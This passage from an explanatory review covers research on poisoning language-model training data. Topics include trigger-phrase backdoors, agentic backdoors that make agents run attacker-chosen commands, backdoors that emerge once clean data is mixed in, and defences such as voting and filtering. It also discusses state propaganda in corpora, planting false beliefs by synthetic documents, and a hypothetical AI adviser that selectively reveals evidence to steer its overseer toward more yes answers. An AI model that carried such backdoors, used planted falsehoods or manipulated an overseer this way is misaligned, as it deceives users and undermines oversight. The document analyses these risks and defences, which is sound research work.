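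where C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Under this formula, poison that makes up a tenth of the share does less damage by a factor of 10^a. Clean text is direct evidence about how to predict clean text, so it competes with the poison in a way that it can't when the behaviour depends on a phrase it never contains.

The Bayesian calculation is only an analogy, and it may fail. A neural network doesn't keep a separate tally for each phrase. Every example changes the same weights, so clean text can weaken a backdoor without mentioning the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which could offset some of the dilution from their extra clean text. Souly and colleagues tested models of the same size with half and twice the usual amount of clean text. The results suggest that dilution is weak, but these runs covered only the two smallest model sizes.

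### What survives further training

When Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia models on only clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. When all of Llama's poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced its backdoor's success rate almost to zero, and neither result follows from the analogy.

Training aimed at the implanted behaviour worked faster. After 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models switched language less than 30% of the time, and similar training brought Pythia's rate close to zero. But a developer could use such training only if she knew roughly what the backdoor did. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training, or whether 250 documents could implant more complex behaviour,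 such as harmful actions by an AI agent.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more complex backdoor survives later training. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used a clean process to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. All their tests used more than 250 poisoned documents. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. When poison made up 0.1% of the data and the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain, the backdoor worked on 13% of prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% with 1.7 billion and 93% with 4 billion. With a rare string as the trigger, it worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest model.

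These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. An agent that produced it in only 2% of attempts would succeed on almost half of its prompts. The measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is.

The training data also contained far more poison than in Souly and colleagues' experiments, with roughly 500,000 poisoned documents at the 0.1% rate. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in a matching run with the full amount. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish but not to make it reliably take a harmful action.

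Larger models sometimes retain less of a planted behaviour. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one well-known company over its rival. After fine-tuning on clean data, models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million kept less than 15%. These results may differ from Hu and colleagues' because of the kind of behaviour planted, since ordinary text contains plenty about well-known companies but nothing about a secret trigger.

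### When clean data strengthens poison

Some backdoors appear only after the developer adds clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists, and it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction. The resulting model answered Michael's ordinary questions in German 72% of the time, and everyone else's in English.

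The same pattern appeared in three other experiments. In one, a model trained on outdated bird names took on a 19th-century persona. In another, a model trained on examples of cheating on tasks, paired with an instruction to care only about passing the test, gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects when given that instruction. In the third, a small image classifier learned to read digits with a white patch as 7, including digits that never had the patch in training.

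| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned examples without the clean contrast | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Takes on a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives harmful answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

A Bayesian could make the same inference. Suppose she sees odd behaviour whenever a user called Michael asks for a list of numbers. The cause could be the task or the name, and she starts out 97% sure that it is the task. The poisoned examples fit both explanations equally well, so no number of them changes her odds, and she still expects nothing odd when Michael asks about something else. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour when other users ask, which rules out the task and leaves the name as the cause.

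Clarke and colleagues express this idea in a simple regression model:

share of the behaviour learned = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q × N))

Here P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%, and adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task gives 76%. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), the figure stays at 3%. With only 250 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data could raise it above 14%.

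The experiments mostly agree with the formula. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data produced no German, and Qwen3-8B, the main model in these tests, needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the backdoor regardless of how much clean data accompanied them. One exception was Gemma-3-4b-it, which learned it from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. These are small models, and Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, not pretraining. They also cite earlier studies in which clean data weakened poison or made no difference. Souly and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Clarke and colleagues, because a pretraining corpus contains plenty of normal text to contrast with the poison.

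The finding matters most for anyone who checks data in batches. A developer who fine-tuned a test model on the 5,000 suspicious lists alone would see no German and might approve them. The backdoor would appear once she mixed them with her own clean data.

### A guarantee from voting

One defence works without any theory of how the learner treats evidence. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote on every answer. The content of an item alone determines which part it goes into, so adding or deleting an item affects only one model. At worst, the chooser gains complete control of that model and moves its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. So

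poisoned items the answer is sure to withstand = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − 1) / 2, rounded down

Suppose 1,000 models vote 620 to 380. The formula gives 119, and after 119 models switch, the vote is still 501 to 499. The guarantee covers deleting genuine records as well as adding poisoned ones. Altering an item counts as both a deletion and an addition, because the new version may go to a different part, so the guarantee covers only 59 alterations. Sorting each part before training and fixing the random seeds also removes the chooser's control over order. Exact copies of an item all go to the same model, so repeating an item can't change more than one vote.

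The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The last column gives the largest number of additions or deletions that still left at least half of the test images guaranteed a correct answer.

| Data | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned items withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
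| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

Photographs take more examples to learn than digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen. With more models, the CIFAR-10 vote became less accurate and its guarantee weaker, because models trained on too few photographs disagree with one another. A cleverer scheme may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean items to get an answer right, a training set of N items can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. It also shows that, if this is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models learn as efficiently as possible.

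Voting looks impractical for pretraining a language model. A vote among k models cannot withstand more than k/2 poisoned items, so protection against 250 documents needs at least 500 models. Splitting the 260 billion tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest training set 500 ways leaves 520 million for each model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 1/500 the size of the one it would replace.

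Voting is more practical for fine-tuning, where every model can start from the same pretrained base. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned 500 copies of a model with a billion parameters to choose the right software tool for a request. Each copy saw 100 of the 50,000 examples. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to change which tool was chosen. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay, but the developer would still pay for 500 models. The guarantee doesn't cover the pretrained base. If the base had a backdoor, all 500 copies could vote for the wrong answer.

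Free text is harder to protect than a choice of tool. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one changed vote early in a sentence can alter everything that follows. The models can't vote on whole answers instead, because few of them will write exactly the same one. Ghitu and Wicker also used 20 models trained on people's preferences between answers. With simple voting, they could guarantee on average only about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine. They could guarantee more when they only had to rule out a particular harmful answer.

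Ghitu and Wicker tested the vote against existing attacks that altered 10% of the preference data, far more than its guarantee covers. These attacks succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model, but less than 6% of the time against the vote.

### Keeping poison out, or limiting what it can do

Most text that outsiders add to the web never reaches a training set. Graf and colleagues simulated what happens to public comments. About 3.4% of the web pages they sampled had comments, 72% of the comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying these gives 0.13%, so someone who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to try almost 200,000 pages. That is an obstacle, though they consider it within reach of automated posting.

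A filter that misses some poison still forces the attacker to plant more documents, though Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch nearly all of it because so little is enough. If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, he has to plant 2,500 to get 250 through. False alarms may also do less harm than they seem to. If the documents in a 260-billion-token training set average 1,000 tokens, a filter that wrongly flags one clean document in 1,000 will flag 260,000 of them. Nobody could read them all, but the developer could delete them and lose only 0.1% of her data. Poison that looks like ordinary prose is a harder problem, because it gives a filter little to detect.

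*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes another defence, in which the developer has a second model rewrite the training data. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and other unnatural text but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, as one would expect, since a good rewrite keeps a document's meaning. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal where each example came from, such as templates and tags, before mixing data from several sources. In their German experiment, taking the names out of every prompt eliminated the backdoor, so this approach could have worked there, but they have not tested it as a defence.

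For agents, Hu and colleagues favour checking actions before they run. Developers can isolate the agent from the rest of the computer, give it only the permissions it needs, and require a person to approve risky commands. Developers can use these checks without finding the poison or knowing the trigger, but the checks still depend on recognising the harmful action, which is easier for a dangerous command than for a subtle flaw in a long piece of code.

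## State media and planted falsehoods in training corpora

A model learned to write gibberish after a trigger phrase from 250 documents, which were the only text that contained the phrase. But someone who wants to change what a model says about a government or a war has to compete with everything else on the web about it. Governments that control their own press publish enough to compete. They can influence models without intending to, because developers collect their pages as training data.

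In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues trace this route from the press to the chatbot in six studies, five on China and one comparing 37 countries.

### Counting the state's text

The Chinese government writes some news articles centrally and directs newspapers to print them. Waight and colleagues gathered 530,694 articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts, and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought using approved news. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set made from web pages, for documents that shared long runs of words with either collection. They found 3.1 million among 189 million (1.64%), about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between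 3% and 24% matched, depending on the name.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other websites that had copied the official wording or drawn on the same source. CulturaX had already been deduplicated, but these pages remained because the rest of their content differed enough.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, a survey from October 2026, Li, Haider and colleagues count state media articles by web address instead. They extracted 118 million of these articles from FineWeb, a widely used collection of training text. About half are repeats, because FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl of the web but not between crawls. They define state media broadly, including the BBC as well as Russia's RT, and label each outlet as editorially independent or controlled.

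State outlets supply 0.2% of the Chinese pages in this survey, an eighth of the share that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. The two teams used different corpora and source lists, but one would expect a gap in this direction if most official wording reaches the web second-hand.

The share is much larger in languages with little text online.

| Language | Pages from state media | Of those, from controlled outlets |
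|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

In English the share has stayed between about 0.2% and 0.6%, but its make-up has changed. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues trace the change to two events. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. In late 2024 many independent publishers began to block web crawlers, and their page counts fell several-fold while those of controlled outlets fell much less. This second shift did not require anyone to plant anything. The figures depend on applying 2025 labels to every year, and those labels, unlike earlier ones, count Voice of America and its sister stations as controlled. With 2022 labels, controlled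 outlets' share still rises from 33% to 82%.

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state's text, gave several GPT and Claude models the first half of each, and checked whether they could supply the rest. The models closely reproduced the rest for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. The developers therefore very probably trained on the state's text, but a model can memorise a slogan without its answers becoming friendlier to the government.

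### From the data to the answers

Only one of the six studies, by Waight and colleagues, changed a model's training data and measured the effect. They took Llama 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model trained on very little Chinese, and further trained it on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from the same state-controlled press on similar topics and from the same years, or a random sample of other Chinese web pages.

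All three sets made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer to almost 80% of 144 political questions asked in Chinese, where 50% would mean no change. That percentage doesn't measure how far the answers moved, but some changed substantially. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country.

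This is good evidence that scripted news can cause such a shift, but weaker evidence of how large the shift would be in a commercial model. The scripted articles came at the end of the main training, and what a network learns last tends to have the most influence. Llama 2's training data also contained little other Chinese text to offset them.

The effect was strongest in Chinese, weaker in Japanese and Korean, and present in English too. If commercial models learned from similar text, their answers about the Chinese government should be more favourable in Chinese. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and had nine research assistants pick the more favourable answer without knowing the original language of either. For questions about China, they picked the originally Chinese answer 75.3%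 of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. With a language model as judge, the figures for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus, and the larger model in each family showed the bigger gap. Questions that users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites gave similar results.

The experimenters chose the language of each question, so these comparisons show that language causes the difference, but not that state media does. People who write in Chinese may view their government more warmly than people who write in English for many reasons, and the random web pages in the Llama experiment also had some effect.

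The comparison across countries shows only a correlation. It covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so the local press is likely to dominate the training text in that language. The less free a country's press, the more often four GPT and Claude models answered questions about it more favourably in its own language than in English. The pattern did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China, so these languages don't simply produce more favourable answers on every subject. But countries with a free press also differ from the others in other ways. Waight and colleagues note, for instance, that competition between news outlets can create a demand for bad news, which may explain why answers about some of the freest countries were slightly less favourable in their own languages.

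The commercial models in the paper date from 2024 or earlier. Waight and colleagues later repeated the memorisation test, the Chinese–English comparison and the 37-country comparison on the newest models available at publication, and the results held.

They argue that each finding has other possible explanations but that state control of the media fits all six best. That seems fair, since the official text is in the data and can move a model in the direction observed. Nobody knows how much of the gap in commercial models that text explains, because nobody has trained such a model without it.

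### What an ideal learner would do with a million copies

When a selection-naive learner reads many documents making the same claim, she multiplies their likelihood ratios as though each author had investigated it independently, so enough documents can convince her of almost any claim.

Now suppose she thinks there is a probability c that a single source is behind all of them and would have produced them whether or not the claim was true. Then

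likelihood ratio = P(documents if the claim is true) / P(documents if the claim is false) ≤ 1/c

The top of the fraction is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. The bottom is at least c, because even if the claim is false, there is a probability c that the source exists and fills the web with the claim. With c = 0.01, no number of documents can multiply her odds by more than 100. If she starts at 1 to 999, her odds can rise to at most 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%.

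In the table, she starts at odds of 1 to 999, and every document she reads makes the claim. A document by an independent author would have a likelihood ratio of 2 in each column. In the third column, independent authors always make the claim if it is true and make it half the time if it is false. In the last column, those figures are 80% and 40%, as they might be on a matter honest people disagree about.

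| Documents read | Belief if she assumes independent authors | Belief with c = 0.01, plain fact | Belief with c = 0.01, disputed matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 51% | 8.4% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 9.1% | 0.2% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 9.1% | 0.1% |

On a disputed matter, the learner's belief peaks at 1.9% after six documents and then falls back to where it began. Fifty independent authors would have disagreed somewhere, so when all fifty documents agree, she concludes that they probably came from one author.

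A second source can raise her belief past the limit that applies to any number of documents from the first. If she gives each of two unconnected sources a 1% chance of making the claim regardless of its truth, the limit on their combined likelihood ratio is 100 × 100, or 10,000, and her belief could reach 91%. She therefore needs to count sources rather than documents, which is hard to do on the web. Judging by their addresses, most of the documents that matched Chinese official text appear to come from unconnected authors.

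The right value of c also depends on the subject. For praise of a leader in a country whose government scripts the news, c might be 0.5 or more, and then all the praise in the corpus could at most double the learner's odds that the leader deserves it. The learner should also give little weight to the absence of criticism where the government removes it.

### Facts that models accept from documents

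Language models don't appear to apply any ceiling of this kind. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied synthetic document fine-tuning in *Believe It or Not*. Safety researchers use this technique to give a model a false belief before testing how it behaves. For each of 24 false facts, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact was true. By design, every document about the fact came from this one source. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

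A model might learn to repeat a false sentence without using it for anything, so Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth in three ways. One planted claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the belief generalised, they had the model write software for an oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To see whether it was robust, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they trained a simple classifier to tell ordinary true statements from false ones using the model's internal representations, and applied it to the planted claims.

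The outcome depended on how plausible the fact was initially. Models readily came to believe invented events from after the end of their original training data and, for the most part, false versions of earlier events and plausible technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. They defended these beliefs in debate and sometimes tried to convert the opponent. Beliefs that contradicted basic science were less robust. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Across the 24 facts, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in success on most tests, so the models resemble a Bayesian in that their priors affected what they came to believe.

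Slocum and colleagues started with a set of poor documents that contradicted one another, referred only vaguely to the planted claim and contained unfilled placeholders for names. They then had a model correct one kind of fault at a time. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly each strengthened belief substantially, while making the documents more realistic mattered much less. In a separate test, they compared documents that cited real, respected people and institutions with documents that cited invented ones or nobody, and found no difference in belief. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

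A likely explanation is that training rewards a model for predicting text, and a story that is the same in every document helps it predict the next document, whoever the story is attributed to. An ideal learner would pay close attention to who was speaking and would find perfect agreement among 40,000 documents suspicious.

When Slocum and colleagues planted falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, letting it reason for up to 1,200 tokens made it almost no more suspicious of them. There were some internal traces of the falsehoods, however. In a stricter test on a smaller model, a classifier trained specifically to separate planted falsehoods from true statements identified most of them, though none of the invented later events and only two of the five false earlier ones. These traces aren't necessarily signs of doubt, since the classifier may have been responding to quirks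 of the synthetic writing.

These results don't directly predict the effect of propaganda. They measure the share of answers that fit the false fact, so a score of 9% or 90% isn't the probability the model gives that fact. Half of the documents in this last stage of training were about one fact, a share that no web campaign could reach in pretraining. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and the least plausible facts needed the most. A model trained on 40,000 rewordings of one account answered direct questions about the fact as well as one trained on more varied documents, but used the fact much less in other tasks. Close copies of a scripted article may therefore teach a model the article's phrases more effectively than its view of the world.

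A false statement in a prompt differs from one in training data because its source is visible to the model. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, put false facts in a marked part of the instructions given to Qwen3-8B. They counted the model as believing a fact only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the instructions as its source. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. It often acted on the fact, but its answers then almost always included a mention that the fact had been supplied.

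Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about many other false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document. After training on 100 facts, the model believed new ones 65% of the time, and after 10,000 it believed them 86% of the time. Internal signs that it regarded the statements as false also largely disappeared. When a user pushed back, the beliefs were still weaker than those from document training. Invented recent events, the easiest facts to plant with documents, were among the hardest to plant this way, because the model had no other knowledge of them and so attributed them to the prompt. Further training that rewarded the model for not citing its source raised the scores again, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this meant training against their own measure.

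A learner who knows her evidence was selected can discount a source only if she remembers it. The untrained model often attributes claims with the phrase "according to the facts provided", but a model trained on documents retains the claims and loses most of the attribution. Labelling each training document with its origin might preserve some of the attribution, but neither study tests that.

### The Pravda network

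The best-known suspected attempt to plant claims in models outside a laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, gathered from Russian state media, officials and friendly influencers. Under the common-source bound, all these sites count as one source. The network seems to have few human readers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots, a tactic the group called "LLM grooming", according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

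The alarm spread in March 2025, when the company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that they repeated the stories in 33% of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised the test because it did not publish all of its questions, worded some of them to evade safety filters, and counted answers as repeating a story even when they mentioned it to flag it as disinformation. In their own test, four chatbots supported a false claim in 21 of 416 answers.

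Later audits have not produced an agreed figure. A July 2026 study by the think tank Demos, reported in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), examined 3,000 answers about claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, automated the process and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that mainstream news had not covered.

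| Audit | What the questions were about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts on Kremlin claims, from famous to obscure | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | About 17% supported or amplified the claims, 52% rebutted them |
| Global Disinformation Index | Contested or false claims absent from mainstream news | About 70% repeated the claim; 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) presented it as true |
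| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions drawn from Kremlin propaganda and from news | Under 10% agreed with the Kremlin's narrative |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions, which is a way of selecting evidence. Greene and Shapiro found the lowest rates on ordinary questions about Ukraine. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, nearly all to narrow questions about details that only Pravda articles covered. Only four of the 34 answers used the site to support a false claim. Researchers call such a topic, on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, a data void. A data void resembles the rare trigger phrase in that nothing competes with the planted text.

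None of these results shows that the network has changed what a model learned in training. The chatbots could search the web, and in the clearest cases the claims were too recent to have been in the training data. When the Global Disinformation Index asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral cited Russia's defence ministry and answered that Russia had captured it as of August 2026. In eight attempts, Mistral gave four different kinds of answer, one of which was that there was no evidence of a capture. Claude also repeated the ministry's claim, but added that it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation.

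Claude's caveat is close to how an ideal learner would reason. The lack of a report can be evidence that an event didn't happen, if someone would have reported it. Suppose independent monitors report nine in ten real captures and never report a false one. If they don't report that Volnoye was captured, the odds that it was fall by a factor of ten, however many state outlets announce the capture.

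Experiments confirm that what a model retrieves can sway its answers. Li and colleagues asked four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Letting the models consult Wikipedia improved their accuracy, measured against Wikipedia's own account, in seven of eight settings, while state media lowered it in eight of 16 settings and improved it in two. When a model saw only one claimant's media, its answers moved towards that country's claim, especially when the articles were in English and written for foreigners. Pooling all the claimants' media made the answers more consistent across languages, but those answers agreed with Wikipedia least of all.

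### The developer as chooser

A developer who prepares a training set can't avoid selecting documents, repeating some of them and deciding their order, and these are the same powers a propagandist uses. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer using all three openly. The Latvian company Tilde built a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. It repeated text in the smaller languages up to 2.5 times, and it gave languages equal exposure at the beginning and end of training so that the larger ones would not dominate.

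Tilde also removed Russian propaganda. It first blocked websites on lists that included those restricted by Latvia's media regulator. The remaining Russian text still contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material, which is unsurprising if official wording spreads in Russia as it does in China. So Bergmanis and colleagues sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

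A filter like this catches copies that a list of websites would miss, but it removes text on a subject whether or not the text is true, so it deletes an exiled journalist's account of the war along with the defence ministry's. The model must then learn about the war mainly from text in other languages, and a developer who deletes a whole subject risks creating a data void.

Matching text against known scripts, as Waight and colleagues did, would be more precise. An ideal learner would lose little if the matches were removed, since the thousandth copy from one source adds almost nothing to the first. If the model can't discount copies, the developer can do so by keeping only a few. But someone has to collect the scripts first, and filtering would affect some subjects much more than others. Removing every match from CulturaX would take out 1.64% of the Chinese documents overall but up to 24%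 of those on some political subjects, including text from which a model might learn the government's position.

Developers' good intentions don't guarantee that a model will resist disinformation either. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared open models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian users. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation in Russian least, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most firmly. The Global Disinformation Index tested filtering at the search stage by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The number of answers for which those sites appeared in the search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, which is too few to tell whether the list helped.

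The legitimacy of such curation depends partly on whether outsiders can examine it, since the same tools could remove criticism of a government or of the developer. Outsiders can currently examine open data thoroughly but commercial data hardly at all. Waight and colleagues could count matching documents in CulturaX, but for GPT and Claude they had to infer the contents from how the models completed half-finished phrases. Tilde built its training set largely from public collections, so someone with its lists of blocked sites and deleted clusters could repeat the filtering and inspect what it removed.

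The regulator who received a drug company's file could allow for missing patients once she knew how many there were. The equivalent here would be for the developer to publish, for each language and broad subject, how many documents entered and left each filter, which sites it blocked, and how many times it repeated the remaining text. Figures for how much of the text shares a common origin would help more than figures for websites. Full publication would also show propagandists which addresses to abandon, so a developer might reasonably give the detailed lists only to an independent auditor. Alyukov and colleagues also call for wider access for auditors, explanations of how chatbots use their sources, and aggregated data on what people ask them, because nobody outside the companies knows how often users ask about a topic in a data void.

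Testing the answers is easier, and Greene and Shapiro's system lets outsiders do it quickly and on a large scale. But such tests can't show why a model gives the answers it does, and a developer can improve the score without fixing the cause. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could close the gap between Chinese and English answers by translating every question behind the scenes. That would leave the state's text in the training data and remove the researchers' main way of detecting its influence.

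## An AI adviser that knows more than its overseer

A language model trained on selected text may in turn select evidence for its users. Someone who consults an AI that has more information about a subject than she does is in much the same position as the judge, except that she may have many questions to settle at once. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) works out how far a misaligned adviser can steer her and how much she can still learn from it.

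In the model, the world is a string of yes-or-no facts. The AI sees all of them, while the human knows only how probable each combination is. She guesses every fact and tries to get as many right as possible. The AI's goal is for her to guess "yes" as often as possible, whatever the truth. Like the prosecutor, it commits in advance to a policy for what it will reveal, and she knows the policy.

### Ten patients and one adviser

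Suppose a doctor must decide whether to prescribe a drug to each of ten patients. Each has a 30% chance of benefiting, independently of the others. To her, prescribing the drug to someone who wouldn't benefit is as bad a mistake as withholding it from someone who would. The manufacturer provides an AI adviser that knows who would benefit and aims for as many prescriptions as possible.

Like the judge, the doctor says yes once the probability that the patient will benefit reaches one half. The prosecutor's p/q ceiling therefore limits the chance of a yes to 2p for a patient whose prior probability is p, or to 1 if 2p exceeds 1. Ten patients with a prior of 0.3 would get at most six prescriptions on average.

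The adviser can reach that limit as the prosecutor did, by recommending the drug for everyone who would benefit and for 3/7 of those who wouldn't. Without advice, the doctor prescribes nothing and makes seven right decisions on average. With the adviser, she still averages seven, because she correctly prescribes the drug to three patients who would benefit and withholds it from four who wouldn't, but wrongly prescribes it to three others.

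If an evaluation measured only the doctor's accuracy, the adviser would appear to have no effect, even though it raised prescriptions from zero to six. Three patients now get a drug that helps them, and three others get one that doesn't. The doctor is indifferent to this trade-off, but a patient who suffers side effects or an insurer who pays for the drug may not be. An honest adviser would also have raised prescriptions, from zero to three, so an increase alone wouldn't prove that the adviser was steering her. The warning sign is that she prescribes the drug to twice as many patients as it helps. As with the judge, committing in advance to a stricter standard would help.

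### A ceiling on how much she can gain

Yachbes and Tardos show how the adviser's success limits the doctor's accuracy. For each patient,

(1 if she is right) + (1 if she says yes) ≤ 1 + (1 if the patient would benefit)

The two sides are equal unless she says no to a patient who would benefit. Across all ten patients, her right decisions and her prescriptions total at most 10 + 3 = 13 on average, so if the adviser gets six prescriptions, she makes at most seven right decisions. When the facts are independent, the adviser can reach the ceiling for each one, so she gains nothing from its knowledge.

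If the facts are linked, evidence about one patient also changes the odds for others, and the adviser may be unable to reach the ceiling for every patient at once. The doctor can then gain, but her gain is limited because the adviser can always draw a second, imaginary set of ten patients from the same prior and show her both sets without revealing which is real. Each set is equally likely to be the real one, so she says yes to every patient who would benefit in at least one of them. Each patient has a 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 chance of meeting that condition, however the patients are linked. The adviser's best policy therefore gets at least 5.1 prescriptions on average, which leaves the doctor with an average of at most 13 − 5.1 = 7.9 right decisions.

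For any prior p up to one half, the fallback gets a yes with probability 2p − p², which is at least 1.5p. Her chance of being right is then at most 1 + p − 1.5p, or 1 − p/2. That is halfway between 1 − p, her chance without advice, and certainty. A similar calculation gives the same result for priors above one half, so

right decisions with the adviser ≤ (number of facts + right decisions alone) / 2

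An adviser of this kind can close at most half the gap between the overseer's own accuracy and a perfect score. The overseer can always get at least half the facts right alone, so the adviser can improve her score by a factor of at most 3/2.

Yachbes and Tardos don't know whether any case comes close to 3/2. Their best example has six linked facts, five with a prior of 0.5 and one with 0.4. Alone, the human gets 3.1 right on average. The individual ceilings would allow an average of 5.8 yes guesses, but the links between the facts limit the adviser to 5. Those 0.8 fewer yes guesses give the human 0.8 more right answers. Her average rises to 3.9, an improvement by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26. The adviser achieves this by narrowing the possibilities to two equally likely combinations each time.

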